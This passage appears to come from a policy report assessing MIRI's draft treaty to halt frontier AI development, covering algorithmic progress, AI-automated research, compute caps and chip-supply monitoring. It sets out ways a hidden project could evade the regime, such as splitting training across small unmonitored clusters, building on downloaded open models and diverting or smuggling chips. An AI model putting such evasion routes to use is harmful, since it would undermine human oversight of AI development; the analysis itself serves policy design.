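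Other effects of a halt are harder to quantify. Researchers might find fewer improvements if they had less computing power for experiments, although Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, doubts that this would slow them dramatically. Companies might also keep their discoveries secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concludes that secrecy could slow small developers substantially, but they would still catch up eventually if some improvements spread through the field.

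Automated research would tend to speed up algorithmic progress, since the historical rates mostly reflect the work of human researchers. Patel and Han relay Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data look like ones an AI system could find by trial and error, by changing the data, training a model and seeing whether it does better.

### Do gains at large scale carry over to small runs?

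The slowest rate in the table matters most if the concern is a small, hidden project. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that for runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by no more than a factor of 20. Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57× also comes from small runs. They expect many improvements to help more in larger models or with longer texts, but their experiments could not show this.

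But runs that count as "small" under MIRI's drafts can still be much larger than the ones in these experiments. The drafts' supervision threshold of 10²² FLOP is a thousand times the size of Patel and Han's biggest run. The closest estimate is Gundlach and colleagues' 2.1× a year, which applies near that threshold but depends on their extrapolation. Scher's data come from real models of roughly that size and point to a much higher rate, but they include the effects of post-training and copying from stronger models, which Gundlach and colleagues leave out.

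Better pre-training methods alone would plausibly weaken the limit slowly, perhaps over six to ten years. For it to fail in two years, most of the improvement would have to come from other sources.

### Better data and copying from stronger models

Much of the algorithmic progress comes from better data. Patel and Han found that newer collections of text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12 between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7 for newer model designs. The older collections were small and crudely filtered, while the newer ones draw on the whole web and are filtered by programs trained to pick out the most useful pages. A research ban would therefore miss much of the progress unless it also covered data, as MIRI's September draft does.

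Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of training text matters less for big models because they have room to absorb mediocre text. They also note that most of the collections they tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, so gains from better selection will eventually run out.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an informal analysis from February 2026, examines the falling cost of matching GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in early 2019. Seven years later, a project called nanochat spent $73, roughly 600 times less, to train a model that matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The analysis offers a guess at the causes: cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, software that uses the chips more fully for 2.5, and better data for 8.

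Excluding the hardware, that is a hundredfold gain in seven years, or about 1.9× a year. The software that uses chips more fully makes a run faster and cheaper but does not change the number of operations, so it wouldn't help anyone stay below a FLOP threshold. It would help someone with a small cluster finish sooner, but the speedup is limited because no program can use more than 100% of a chip.

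Distillation, in which a student model copies a stronger teacher model, can produce much larger savings. Ho's essay mentions DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3% of the computation. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count only the student's computation and ignore the teacher's, so distillation shows up as a large gain in efficiency.

During a halt, student models could catch up only with the best models that existed when it began. Scher's 20× is therefore a reasonable guess for how quickly existing capabilities would spread to smaller developers, but it probably overstates how quickly anyone could reach superintelligence, because there would be no superintelligent model to copy. If governments acted only after a dangerous system existed, the 20× rate would apply to that system too.

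### What a limit on the first training run leaves open

A developer can also improve a model after pre-training. One study listed with Epoch AI's *AI software progress* concludes that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Ho's survey estimates that the gain was equivalent to using roughly ten times the training compute. That is about two years of progress at the historical rate of 3× a year.

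MIRI's drafts limit post-training to 10²³ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could reach in about ten weeks. Scher believes that the vast majority of models from 2023 to 2025 used less than a tenth as much computation for post-training as for pre-training. A developer could therefore give a model pre-trained with 10²⁴ FLOP all the post-training that was normal in 2025 without exceeding the limit. The limit would affect developers of larger models and those who rely heavily on reinforcement learning, as xAI did with Grok 4.

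Running a model for longer can improve its results without further training. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 10% of the time and a program can reliably check its answers, as is often possible with computer code. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 88% after 20 attempts. In practice, a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason, and many tasks have no reliable checker.

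The cost of these extra attempts is falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark result had dropped 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed about 3× of that to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that 3× a year is close to the rate for pre-training. If that rate continued for four years, the same chips could do about 80 times as much work of the same quality. However, the February 2026 analysis of GPT-2 and nanochat attributes most of this trend to distillation. If that is right, the trend would slow once the strongest models stopped improving.

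Scher argues that inference costs are usually too small to hold back somebody who wants to do harm, and cites a study in which AI systems produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A critic replied that costs do matter for the most demanding tasks today's models can perform. Barnett adds that if dangerous results required a great deal of inference, developers might need big clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

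Developers can also improve the software around a model, for example by letting it search the web, run code, keep notes or divide a job among several copies of itself. Ho's survey includes an estimate of the gains from improvements made after training, which include such software, better prompts and fine-tuning. By that estimate, a single improvement usually helps as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute. A programmer can write most of the software on a laptop, and some of it would remain legal even under MIRI's September draft.

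Finally, a halt could not recall models already released. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both figures are above the proposed ceiling, and anyone can download either model. Barnett writes that the weights of the top open models take up around a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

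A secret project could therefore start with a released model, then apply the permitted amount of post-training and build better software around it, or use it to train a smaller one. Barnett also warns that developers might eventually spread one large training run across many small clusters, each legal on its own. If improvements like these later made a released model dangerous, Barnett thinks it could be effectively impossible to stop people from running it on clusters too small to monitor.

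## Would limits on computing power slow algorithmic research by themselves?

If new methods come mainly from large experiments, a limit on computing power would slow research as well as training, and a separate ban on research would add little. If a few chips are enough to find new methods, algorithms would keep improving, and the limit would weaken unless governments also restricted research.

### What 36 innovations cost to develop

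In 2025, Barnett made the first attempt to measure how much computing power algorithmic innovations take. Barnett selected 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two of the best open models of their time, regardless of how often other researchers had cited the innovations. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in every training run reported in the original paper, including runs in which the researchers removed a component to see what it contributed. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips the researchers used.

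| Innovation | What it does | Operations used in the experiments | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into fragments of words | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 hours |
| Transformer | The network design behind most leading models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 11 hours |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 days |
| FlashAttention | Does the transformer's central calculation with less movement of data | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 7 days |
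| ZeRO | Divides the memory needed for training among many chips | Negligible | Not applicable; the tests used hardware equal to about 50 H100s |

Nine of the 36 innovations, including ZeRO, took a negligible number of operations to develop. Many methods of this kind are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers can check that the answer is right without training a whole model, although a test may need many chips at once.

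Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap. Limiting total operations to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. MIRI's drafts are looser than either cap, since they allow undeclared clusters of sixteen H100s and unsupervised runs of up to 10²² FLOP. The true losses would probably be smaller, because researchers could have planned their experiments more carefully or run fewer chips for longer. Barnett infers that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic research much in rival countries.

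Excluding the nine innovations that took almost no computation, the number of operations per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Across all the innovations, the speed of the hardware used roughly doubled each year. If these trends continued until 2028, a typical innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks that caps at that level might slow progress. Cheaper chips explain only part of the growth. Researchers also tend to use more chips when they have more, and a laboratory with a thousand has little reason to test whether sixteen would be enough.

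The study leaves out much of the computing power that went into the innovations. Researchers rarely publish their failures, so Barnett could count only the experiments that appeared in successful papers. The count omits the larger tests that often came later in other people's work, and the earlier, sometimes bigger runs that produced knowledge every project built on. The study also excludes post-training and anything that closed laboratories such as OpenAI did not publish.

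Failed experiments alone probably wouldn't change the result for the ideas that needed the least computing power. If "Attention Is All You Need" had required twenty unpublished experiments of the same size for each one it reported, the whole project would still have taken one H100 about ten days. But if a project reported 10²¹ operations, using twenty times as many on failed experiments would put its total well above GPT-2's.

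A bigger weakness is that Barnett counts every innovation equally, however much it helped. Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated came from two changes. The transformer took little computing power to develop, but finding the right balance between model size and training data takes a lot, because it requires training models of many different sizes. A cap that blocked half of the innovations might therefore have blocked much more or much less than half of the progress.

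### Gains that appear only at scale

Small experiments can mislead researchers about large models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, so a laboratory confined to small runs would have seen only part of it. Without large runs, researchers might still have such ideas but would find it harder to tell which were worth pursuing.

Companies with fewer chips already face a mild version of this problem. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, Minimax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI calls having so much less computing power a huge handicap, partly because it makes experiments harder to run. Yet Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

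Some of that catching up is copying, so it doesn't show that a company with a tenth of the chips can innovate at the same speed. But Chinese laboratories also produce new methods. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett traced in DeepSeek-V3, though that count may be too high because developers are more likely to cite their own work than other people's.

Large tests would matter less during a halt than they do in frontier development. A company about to spend a billion dollars on a training run has to know whether a method works at that size, but someone trying to get more out of a run of 10²² FLOP only has to test it at 10²² FLOP, which would be legal and cheap as long as nobody restricts the research. A halt would cut off new knowledge from giant runs, but small models would keep improving, probably at the slower rates that researchers have measured in small runs.

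Untested ideas would add to the overhang, because someone who broke the halt with a large cluster could test years' worth of promising methods at once.

### How much research slows when compute is cut

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that relates what goes in to what comes out. A simple version treats researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments as equally important:

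rate of algorithmic progress = √labour × √compute

If a government cut the compute for experiments to a fifth and every researcher kept working, progress would fall to 1/√5 of its previous rate, or about 45%. Closing a hundredfold gap would then take a little over nine years, compared with 4.2 years at the historical rate of threefold a year.

The exponents are uncertain, but other plausible values give similar answers. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With those values, research slows by a factor of 2.1.

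The same formula suggests that a very severe cut would almost stop research. If a laboratory went from 100,000 H100s to sixteen, progress would be about 80 times slower. That is hard to reconcile with Barnett's finding that eight H100s would have been enough for half of the innovations. One reason for the mismatch is that forecasters choose the exponents to describe moderate changes from today's conditions, and nobody knows whether they hold for a cut of several thousandfold. Barnett shows which projects were feasible on a few chips, but not how quickly a laboratory could have completed them or how many failed attempts it would have had the computing power to make.

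A training threshold might not reduce the computing power available for experiments. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete more than 800 runs a day just below MIRI's supervision threshold. Article VIII would forbid many of them as restricted research, but the threshold by itself limits only the size of each experiment. To get the slowdown in the formula, governments would have to limit the total computing power a developer uses for research. Barnett's study considers such a budget, for example 10²¹ FLOP a month.

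### What freezing the growth of compute would do

Governments could also stop the supply of chips from growing while letting researchers keep the ones they have, as Sanders's moratorium on new data centres would do in the United States. Shortly before he proposed it, participants in an online forum tried to estimate the effect of a general freeze.

The AI Futures Model forecasts when AI systems will take over AI research. It assumes that ten times as much compute for experiments produces about 2.5 times as much research effort. Compute for experiments was growing about threefold a year and the human workforce about twofold, so one of the model's developers calculated that compute accounted for about 70% of the growth in effort. In the model, stopping the growth of compute for both experiments and training at the start of 2027 delays the first system that can automate a company's coding from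 2030 to 2039.

Stopping it two years later, at the start of 2029, delays that system only until March 2031, because companies would by then already have nearly enough chips to build it. But even the later freeze lengthens the time between automated coding and superintelligence from 1.3 years to about four.

Another participant used a much rougher argument to reach a similar figure for an early freeze. If about half of all progress comes directly from more hardware, and about half of algorithmic progress also depends on hardware growth, a freeze would leave progress at a quarter of its original speed. Neither estimate is a measurement. The developer also left automation out of the simplified calculation, reasoning that AI labour would make the freeze less effective, shortages of compute for experiments would make it more effective, and the two effects might roughly cancel out.

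### What AI systems now contribute to research

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the source of most of the evidence that has appeared since Scher and colleagues decided to let existing models run.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

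Anthropic's experiments are more directly relevant to a halt. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The 52-fold speedup is partly due to how much room for improvement the original code left, so the same gain is unlikely in a real training run.

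In a more open-ended test, Claude agents looked for ways a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured the gap in performance between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, then scored the work by how much of that gap it closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. Their computing power cost about $18,000, roughly half the release price of a single H100.

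People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models. This supports the view that researchers need large runs to confirm what they find in small ones. But today's models are best at experiments that need little compute and have a clear score, and a cap on training runs would still allow those.

Claude is not as good at deciding what to work on. Anthropic had its models suggest a next step at 129 points where a researcher had chosen poorly. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

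By September 2026, Anthropic was regularly publishing measures of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind that estimate. AI-driven work used a smaller share of computing power, about 12% of the company's research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

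*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an outside check that METR provided in November, for which its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Their estimate of a twofold acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

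### Whether compute still holds automated research back

A twofold acceleration implies a much larger increase in research labour, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, and Cotra estimates two to three times as fast. Labour is only one input to better methods, so under the square-root formula it has to grow by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate for today to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

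Greenblatt was much more sceptical earlier in the year. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he thought it very unlikely that AI was helping Anthropic's staff as much as a fourfold speedup on all their work would. METR's findings make a large gain more plausible, though Cotra derives the figure of ten from assumptions about how research works rather than from measurement.

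Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and Tadepalli calculates that AI's share is less than half once this is taken into account. Given the exponents, doubling the rate of progress through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour, but only twice as much if compute for experiments also doubles. If so, a limit on research compute would remove a large part of the acceleration, and Tadepalli favours such limits.

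METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic was still free to buy more chips, so this finding doesn't show what would happen if it couldn't, though it seems to count against Tadepalli. Outsiders can't examine the question more closely because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

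The speedup in Cotra's figures would roughly cancel the delay that a halt gains from a substantial cut in compute. If better methods arrive two to three times as fast, algorithms would close a hundredfold gap in 1.4 to 2.1 years instead of 4.2. Cutting compute for experiments to a fifth would lengthen that to between three and five years.

A halt would also remove part of what drives the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers now keep getting better AI assistants, but during a halt they would be limited to roughly the models they had when it began. Cotra points out that ideas get harder to find, so a faster rate of progress lasts only if research labour also grows faster. With a fixed stock of chips and no better models, the boost from AI would be large at first and then fade.

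### What a halt would have to control if models keep running

Once AI systems do the research, chips run the researchers as well as the experiments, so cutting the chips to a fifth also cuts the number of AI researchers to a fifth. Many copies of a model working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so suppose effective labour falls only by a factor of √5. Research then slows by a factor of 5^0.75, or about 3.3, compared with 2.2 when people do the work.

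Limits on total compute therefore slow automated research more than human research. A hidden group with sixteen H100s would have to divide them between running its models and testing the ideas they produce. If the formula held over such a wide range, which is doubtful, the group would work about 700 times more slowly than a fully automated company with 100,000 H100s.

The greater danger is in the large declared data centres, where inspectors would have to know what the existing models were working on. This is hard because work on a better training algorithm can look much like ordinary programming.

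Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI development, rather than halting it, by limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities. To track this, companies would log every job on their chips and identify any AI agent that started an experiment. Running a model inside the company would count as capabilities work if the model was helping to design algorithms, produce training data or train a stronger system. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. This would make research 1.8 to 2.4 times slower, depending on which of the two versions of the formula is used.

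Such accounts would miss research that needs very little computation. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) treats this research as negligible. That assumption is reasonable if the aim is to slow a company down for a few years, but it is risky for a halt that has to last for decades, because many of the innovations in Barnett's study needed little computation.

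Developers could also make the models themselves worse at AI research. Anthropic said in November that it had done this with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to *Anthropic承认限制直接加速AI开发的能力* (杨, 2026) in the Chinese outlet DoNews. It kept their skill at writing fast code for AI chips and at improving the design of language models at about the level of an earlier model, and said that general programming had not suffered. Nobody outside the company has shown how well this works. General programming is also a large part of AI research, so a model that keeps that skill can still do much of the work.

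None of these controls would reach copies of open models that people have already downloaded, although a chip shortage would limit how much research those copies could do. If the world's stock of AI computing power kept tripling every year during a halt, as it did in 2025, companies could run three times as many AI researchers and experiments each year as the year before, without improving any model. By the formula for automated research, that would increase their research effort about 2.3-fold a year, which could offset much of the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

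## Must chip production be capped, or only tracked?

Every new chip adds computing power that could be used for automated research or a forbidden training run. Governments have four main options and could combine some of them.

| Option | What factories could still do | What would keep growing |
|---|---|---|
| Track new chips | Make any number of chips, as long as inspectors can follow each one into a monitored site | The number of chips and the power of each |
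| Cap yearly output | Make chips up to a set total | The stock, until retirements match new production |
| Freeze improvement | Make any number of chips to today's designs | The number of chips |
| Stop production | Make no AI chips | Nothing; the stock shrinks as chips wear out |

MIRI's September draft requires chip tracking and restricts research into better chips. Those restrictions would amount to a freeze if officials classed the research as banned. The November draft keeps the tracking and the research restrictions, and adds an optional cap on production. Neither draft would stop production, except at factories that inspectors cannot monitor.

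### What Article VI requires

An AI chip contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the dies working. Under Article VI, inspectors would monitor both parts from manufacture through testing, packaging, assembly and sale to installation in a declared data centre. If inspectors could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

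Under Article V, governments would keep a register of the chips in large clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so an owner could not report good chips as scrap and sell them.

The rules are stricter for the machines that make chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but under the November draft, a sale of manufacturing equipment would need the consensus of the Executive Council. The United States could therefore veto China's purchase of a lithography machine (which prints circuits onto silicon), and vice versa. Under the September draft, a sale would need only a risk assessment. Scher and colleagues explain that a chip lasts only a few years, whereas a factory can supply a country for much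 longer. They worry that a government could join the agreement, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor equipment. Members would also need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips, which MIRI's September draft defines as anything made on a 28-nanometre process or better. That includes the processors in most recent phones and laptops, so staying out would put a country at a serious disadvantage.

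The presumption in favour of chip sales would reverse American policy toward China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s, an Nvidia chip similar to the H100 but with more memory, would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. MIRI would accept such sales because the chips would go to monitored sites. Anyone who expects China to leave the agreement one day would see the sales as supplying a future violator.

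Under the seventh paragraph of the November article, the Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips", which should leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. Since the council acts by consensus, there would be no cap unless both the United States and China wanted one. The paragraph also does not specify a unit for the cap. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing capacity of 23 million H100s. A cap on the number of chips would not account for that fourfold difference.

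### Why MIRI would let factories keep producing

Scher and colleagues considered banning AI chip production and decided against it. New chips can run today's models for medicine, business and other permitted uses, and they think monitoring can keep the same chips from being used for forbidden training. Access to chips also gives countries a reason to join the agreement. A ban would still require inspectors to check that factories were making only other kinds of chips.

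Scher and colleagues concede that a ban would greatly delay a country that broke the agreement. If governments decommissioned both the existing chips and the industry that makes them, that country might need a decade or more to build the hardware for a superintelligence. If the chips remained, it might need very little time. Scher and colleagues do not think this delay clearly outweighs the drawbacks of a ban, but they would consider banning all new AI chips if governments could not monitor production and prevent smuggling.

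### Can inspectors watch the supply chain?

The case for monitoring rests on how few companies can do each step of chip production. Scher and colleagues believe that only two or three of TSMC's plants support the process behind most AI chips, and those plants depend on ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore compare component counts at different stages of production. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips contains two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory, so missing memory might mean that chips have been assembled in secret.

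Export controls on this supply chain have had poor results so far. The United States has tried for several years to keep advanced chips and their components from Chinese companies. Yet a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI reports that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both components in 2024 and 2025. Chinese firms had also built up more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before controls on it took effect in December 2024. About a third of the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory.

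China would be a member of MIRI's agreement, with inspectors in its factories and data centres, whereas export controls require American officials to keep goods out of a country that wants them. The smuggling still matters, because the agreement has to work when a member cheats. It also supports MIRI's decision to track memory and logic dies as well as finished chips.

China's own production is a harder problem for the claim that a few foreign companies control everything. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's logic dies without EUV machines. It uses an older kind of lithography and prints the pattern in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. About half of Huawei's 2026 chips, a model called the 950PR, probably use ordinary low-power memory instead of HBM. Scher and colleagues suggest identifying AI chips by features that include large HBM capacity and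 circuits for multiplying matrices. The 950PR would lack the first, but inspectors could still recognise it by the second.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's total. Using only Chinese memory, Huawei would produce around 1 million a year by 2028. On optimistic assumptions about memory production, it could produce 12 to 18 million in 2030. Under a treaty that monitors clusters as small as 16 H100s, even the 2026 output would be enough for 55,000 monitored clusters.

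The Chinese industry is concentrated too, though. SMIC makes most of the logic dies and CXMT makes most of the HBM, while XMC makes much less. Monitoring looks feasible if it includes these firms from the beginning, along with a few others likely to make HBM by 2030. That requires China's cooperation, so a coalition of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could not do it alone.

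### What satellites can and cannot see

Outsiders can learn a good deal about large data centres without any cooperation. Epoch AI has used satellite images to follow the construction of Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing land there in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Analysts could tell because the turning fans on its cooling towers left coloured streaks in the images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that by August 2026 the site had 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

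Huawei's Horinger data centre is one of China's largest for AI, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). It is still large for the purposes of a halt, because even at half its rated speed it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about ten weeks.

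The satellite images do not show what is inside the buildings. Epoch AI estimated the chip types partly from what Huawei had available, and based its projections on a report that about 76% of the racks in the area were occupied. An error of 6% in its total for the site would be roughly 5,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites can help inspectors find an undeclared site of this size, but they can't confirm that every chip in a declared site is still there.

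Estimates for China as a whole are much less reliable. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, who have tracked more than 1,000 facilities themselves, report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) that published figures for the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power unless it requires sellers to identify their customers or takes a similar step. Inspectors would need a reliable starting inventory to tell whether anything was missing.

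### How much a small leak would matter

Suppose that factories make 5 million H100-equivalents a year and that 0.1% of them disappear on the way to monitored sites. At half their rated speed, or 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the 5,000 missing chips would reach MIRI's limit in:

10²⁴ ÷ (5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 2.3 days

Five million is now far too low. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts Nvidia's share of the computing power that the main chip companies shipped in the last quarter of 2025 at 65.5%, which implies a total of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents for that quarter. If Nvidia's share has stayed the same, the 23 million H100-equivalents it is expected to ship in 2026 imply about 35 million for the industry.

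| Yearly output in H100-equivalents | 0.1% of that output | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 5,000 | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |
| 23 million (Nvidia, 2026) | 23,000 | 12 hours | 8.3 months |
| 35 million (rough industry total, 2026) | 35,000 | 8 hours | 5.4 months |

A cap on chip production would do little to enforce the 10²⁴ limit, since even the smallest leak in the table would supply enough chips to exceed it in a weekend. A cap would be much more useful against larger training runs. Cutting chip output from 35 million to 5 million would lengthen a secret project of Grok 4's size from less than half a year to more than three years, giving inspectors much more time to find it.

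Thieves taking 23,000 H100-equivalents would need to move only about 5,900 of Nvidia's newest chips, which are much more powerful than an H100. Those would fill 82 of the company's standard 72-chip racks. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. Somebody could split the chips among 23 sites of the smaller size, and each site could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

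Industry statistics are too imprecise to reveal the loss of one chip in a thousand, since Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales usually have 90% confidence intervals that span a factor of about two. Inspectors would have to count individual chips and parts. Factories discard faulty dies and failed packages at every stage, so inspectors would also have to rule out ordinary waste as the cause of any shortfall. Tracking is easier because five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Chips sold to thousands of smaller customers would be the hardest to follow.

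### Breakout time with and without a cap

A government that openly left the agreement could seize the monitored chips on its own territory, so it would not need to smuggle any. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the chip-industry newsletter *Weekly*. That would be enough to complete a training run of Grok 4's size in five days. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022. The United States could complete the same run in hours.

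A cap imposed today would not change those numbers, but it could matter a great deal if superintelligence needs far more computation than any model so far. A training run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's would take about 500 days on the Chinese chips, and other countries could respond in that time. But Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If China's stock of chips grew at that rate for three years, the same run would take about 32 days.

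Better algorithms would shorten the training run more than extra chips would. At MIRI's rate of threefold improvement per year, three years of algorithmic progress would cut the 500 days to about 18, even if China added no chips. If its chip stock grew as well, the run would take little more than a day. A cap on chips therefore can't replace limits on research, but limiting research alone would leave a growing stock of chips for the next violator.

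The same growth would add to the overhang at the end of the halt, unless governments had capped production. Under a 2026 proposal for a hardware moratorium, posted on an online forum, governments could address this by lifting the restrictions in small steps. That would work for a planned ending, but not if the halt collapsed, because nobody would be in charge of the steps.

The cap in the November draft seems meant to prevent "accumulation of excess chip production capacity", but it limits only what factories make. Factories that ran at a third of their capacity during the halt could run at full speed once their government left the agreement. Epoch AI assumes that turning a blank memory wafer into a finished AI chip takes about five months. Limiting capacity would also require restricting chipmaking equipment. Article VI restricts the sale of this equipment but does not require anyone to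 dismantle what they already have.

### What a freeze or a complete stop would add

Better chips can defeat a halt even if factories do not make more chips. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin design delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as its predecessor. A secret data centre could therefore do more than five times as much work with the same electricity supply and look no different from outside. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's chips rose by about 65%, but their total computing power doubled because the company had moved to more powerful models. A freeze on chip performance would ensure that a cap on the number of chips still limited computing power, and would make secret data centres harder to hide.

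A freeze would also lock in America's lead. TSMC can pack transistors about twice as densely as SMIC, and Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the peak speed of Huawei's best chip. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking layers of logic, but its first AI chip built this way is not due until 2030, and a freeze would prevent its release.

The forum proposal goes furthest, with a halt on the production and sale of all new AI chips for data centres, enforced through export controls on EUV machines and agreements with factories. The argument is that nobody can reliably verify limits on software or training, whereas a leading-edge factory costs more than $20 billion, takes years to build and is nearly impossible to hide. A complete halt also makes inspection simpler, because any chip with a recent manufacturing date is evidence of a violation. If production is legal, inspectors have to establish where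 each new chip was supposed to go.

Huawei's chips are a problem for this proposal because SMIC makes them without EUV machines. Factories that make phone processors can also make AI chips, so the industry would still exist under a ban on AI chip production, and enforcing the ban would require inspectors in the same plants that Article VI would monitor. A secret factory seems unlikely while legal chips are plentiful and inspectors watch the equipment makers. A ban would raise the price of illegal chips, and with it the reward for making them. However, a state that wanted a few thousand chips would probably find it easier to divert them from existing data centres.

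A production stop would also take years to shrink the stock of chips substantially. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, about 84% of all chips are less than two years old. Assuming each chip lasts five years, at least 84% of the stock would still work three years after production ended, and nearly all of it would fail over the next two years. Careful owners might keep chips running longer. A stop of ten years or more would remove most of the hardware and most of the services that run on it.

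### What the limits would cost

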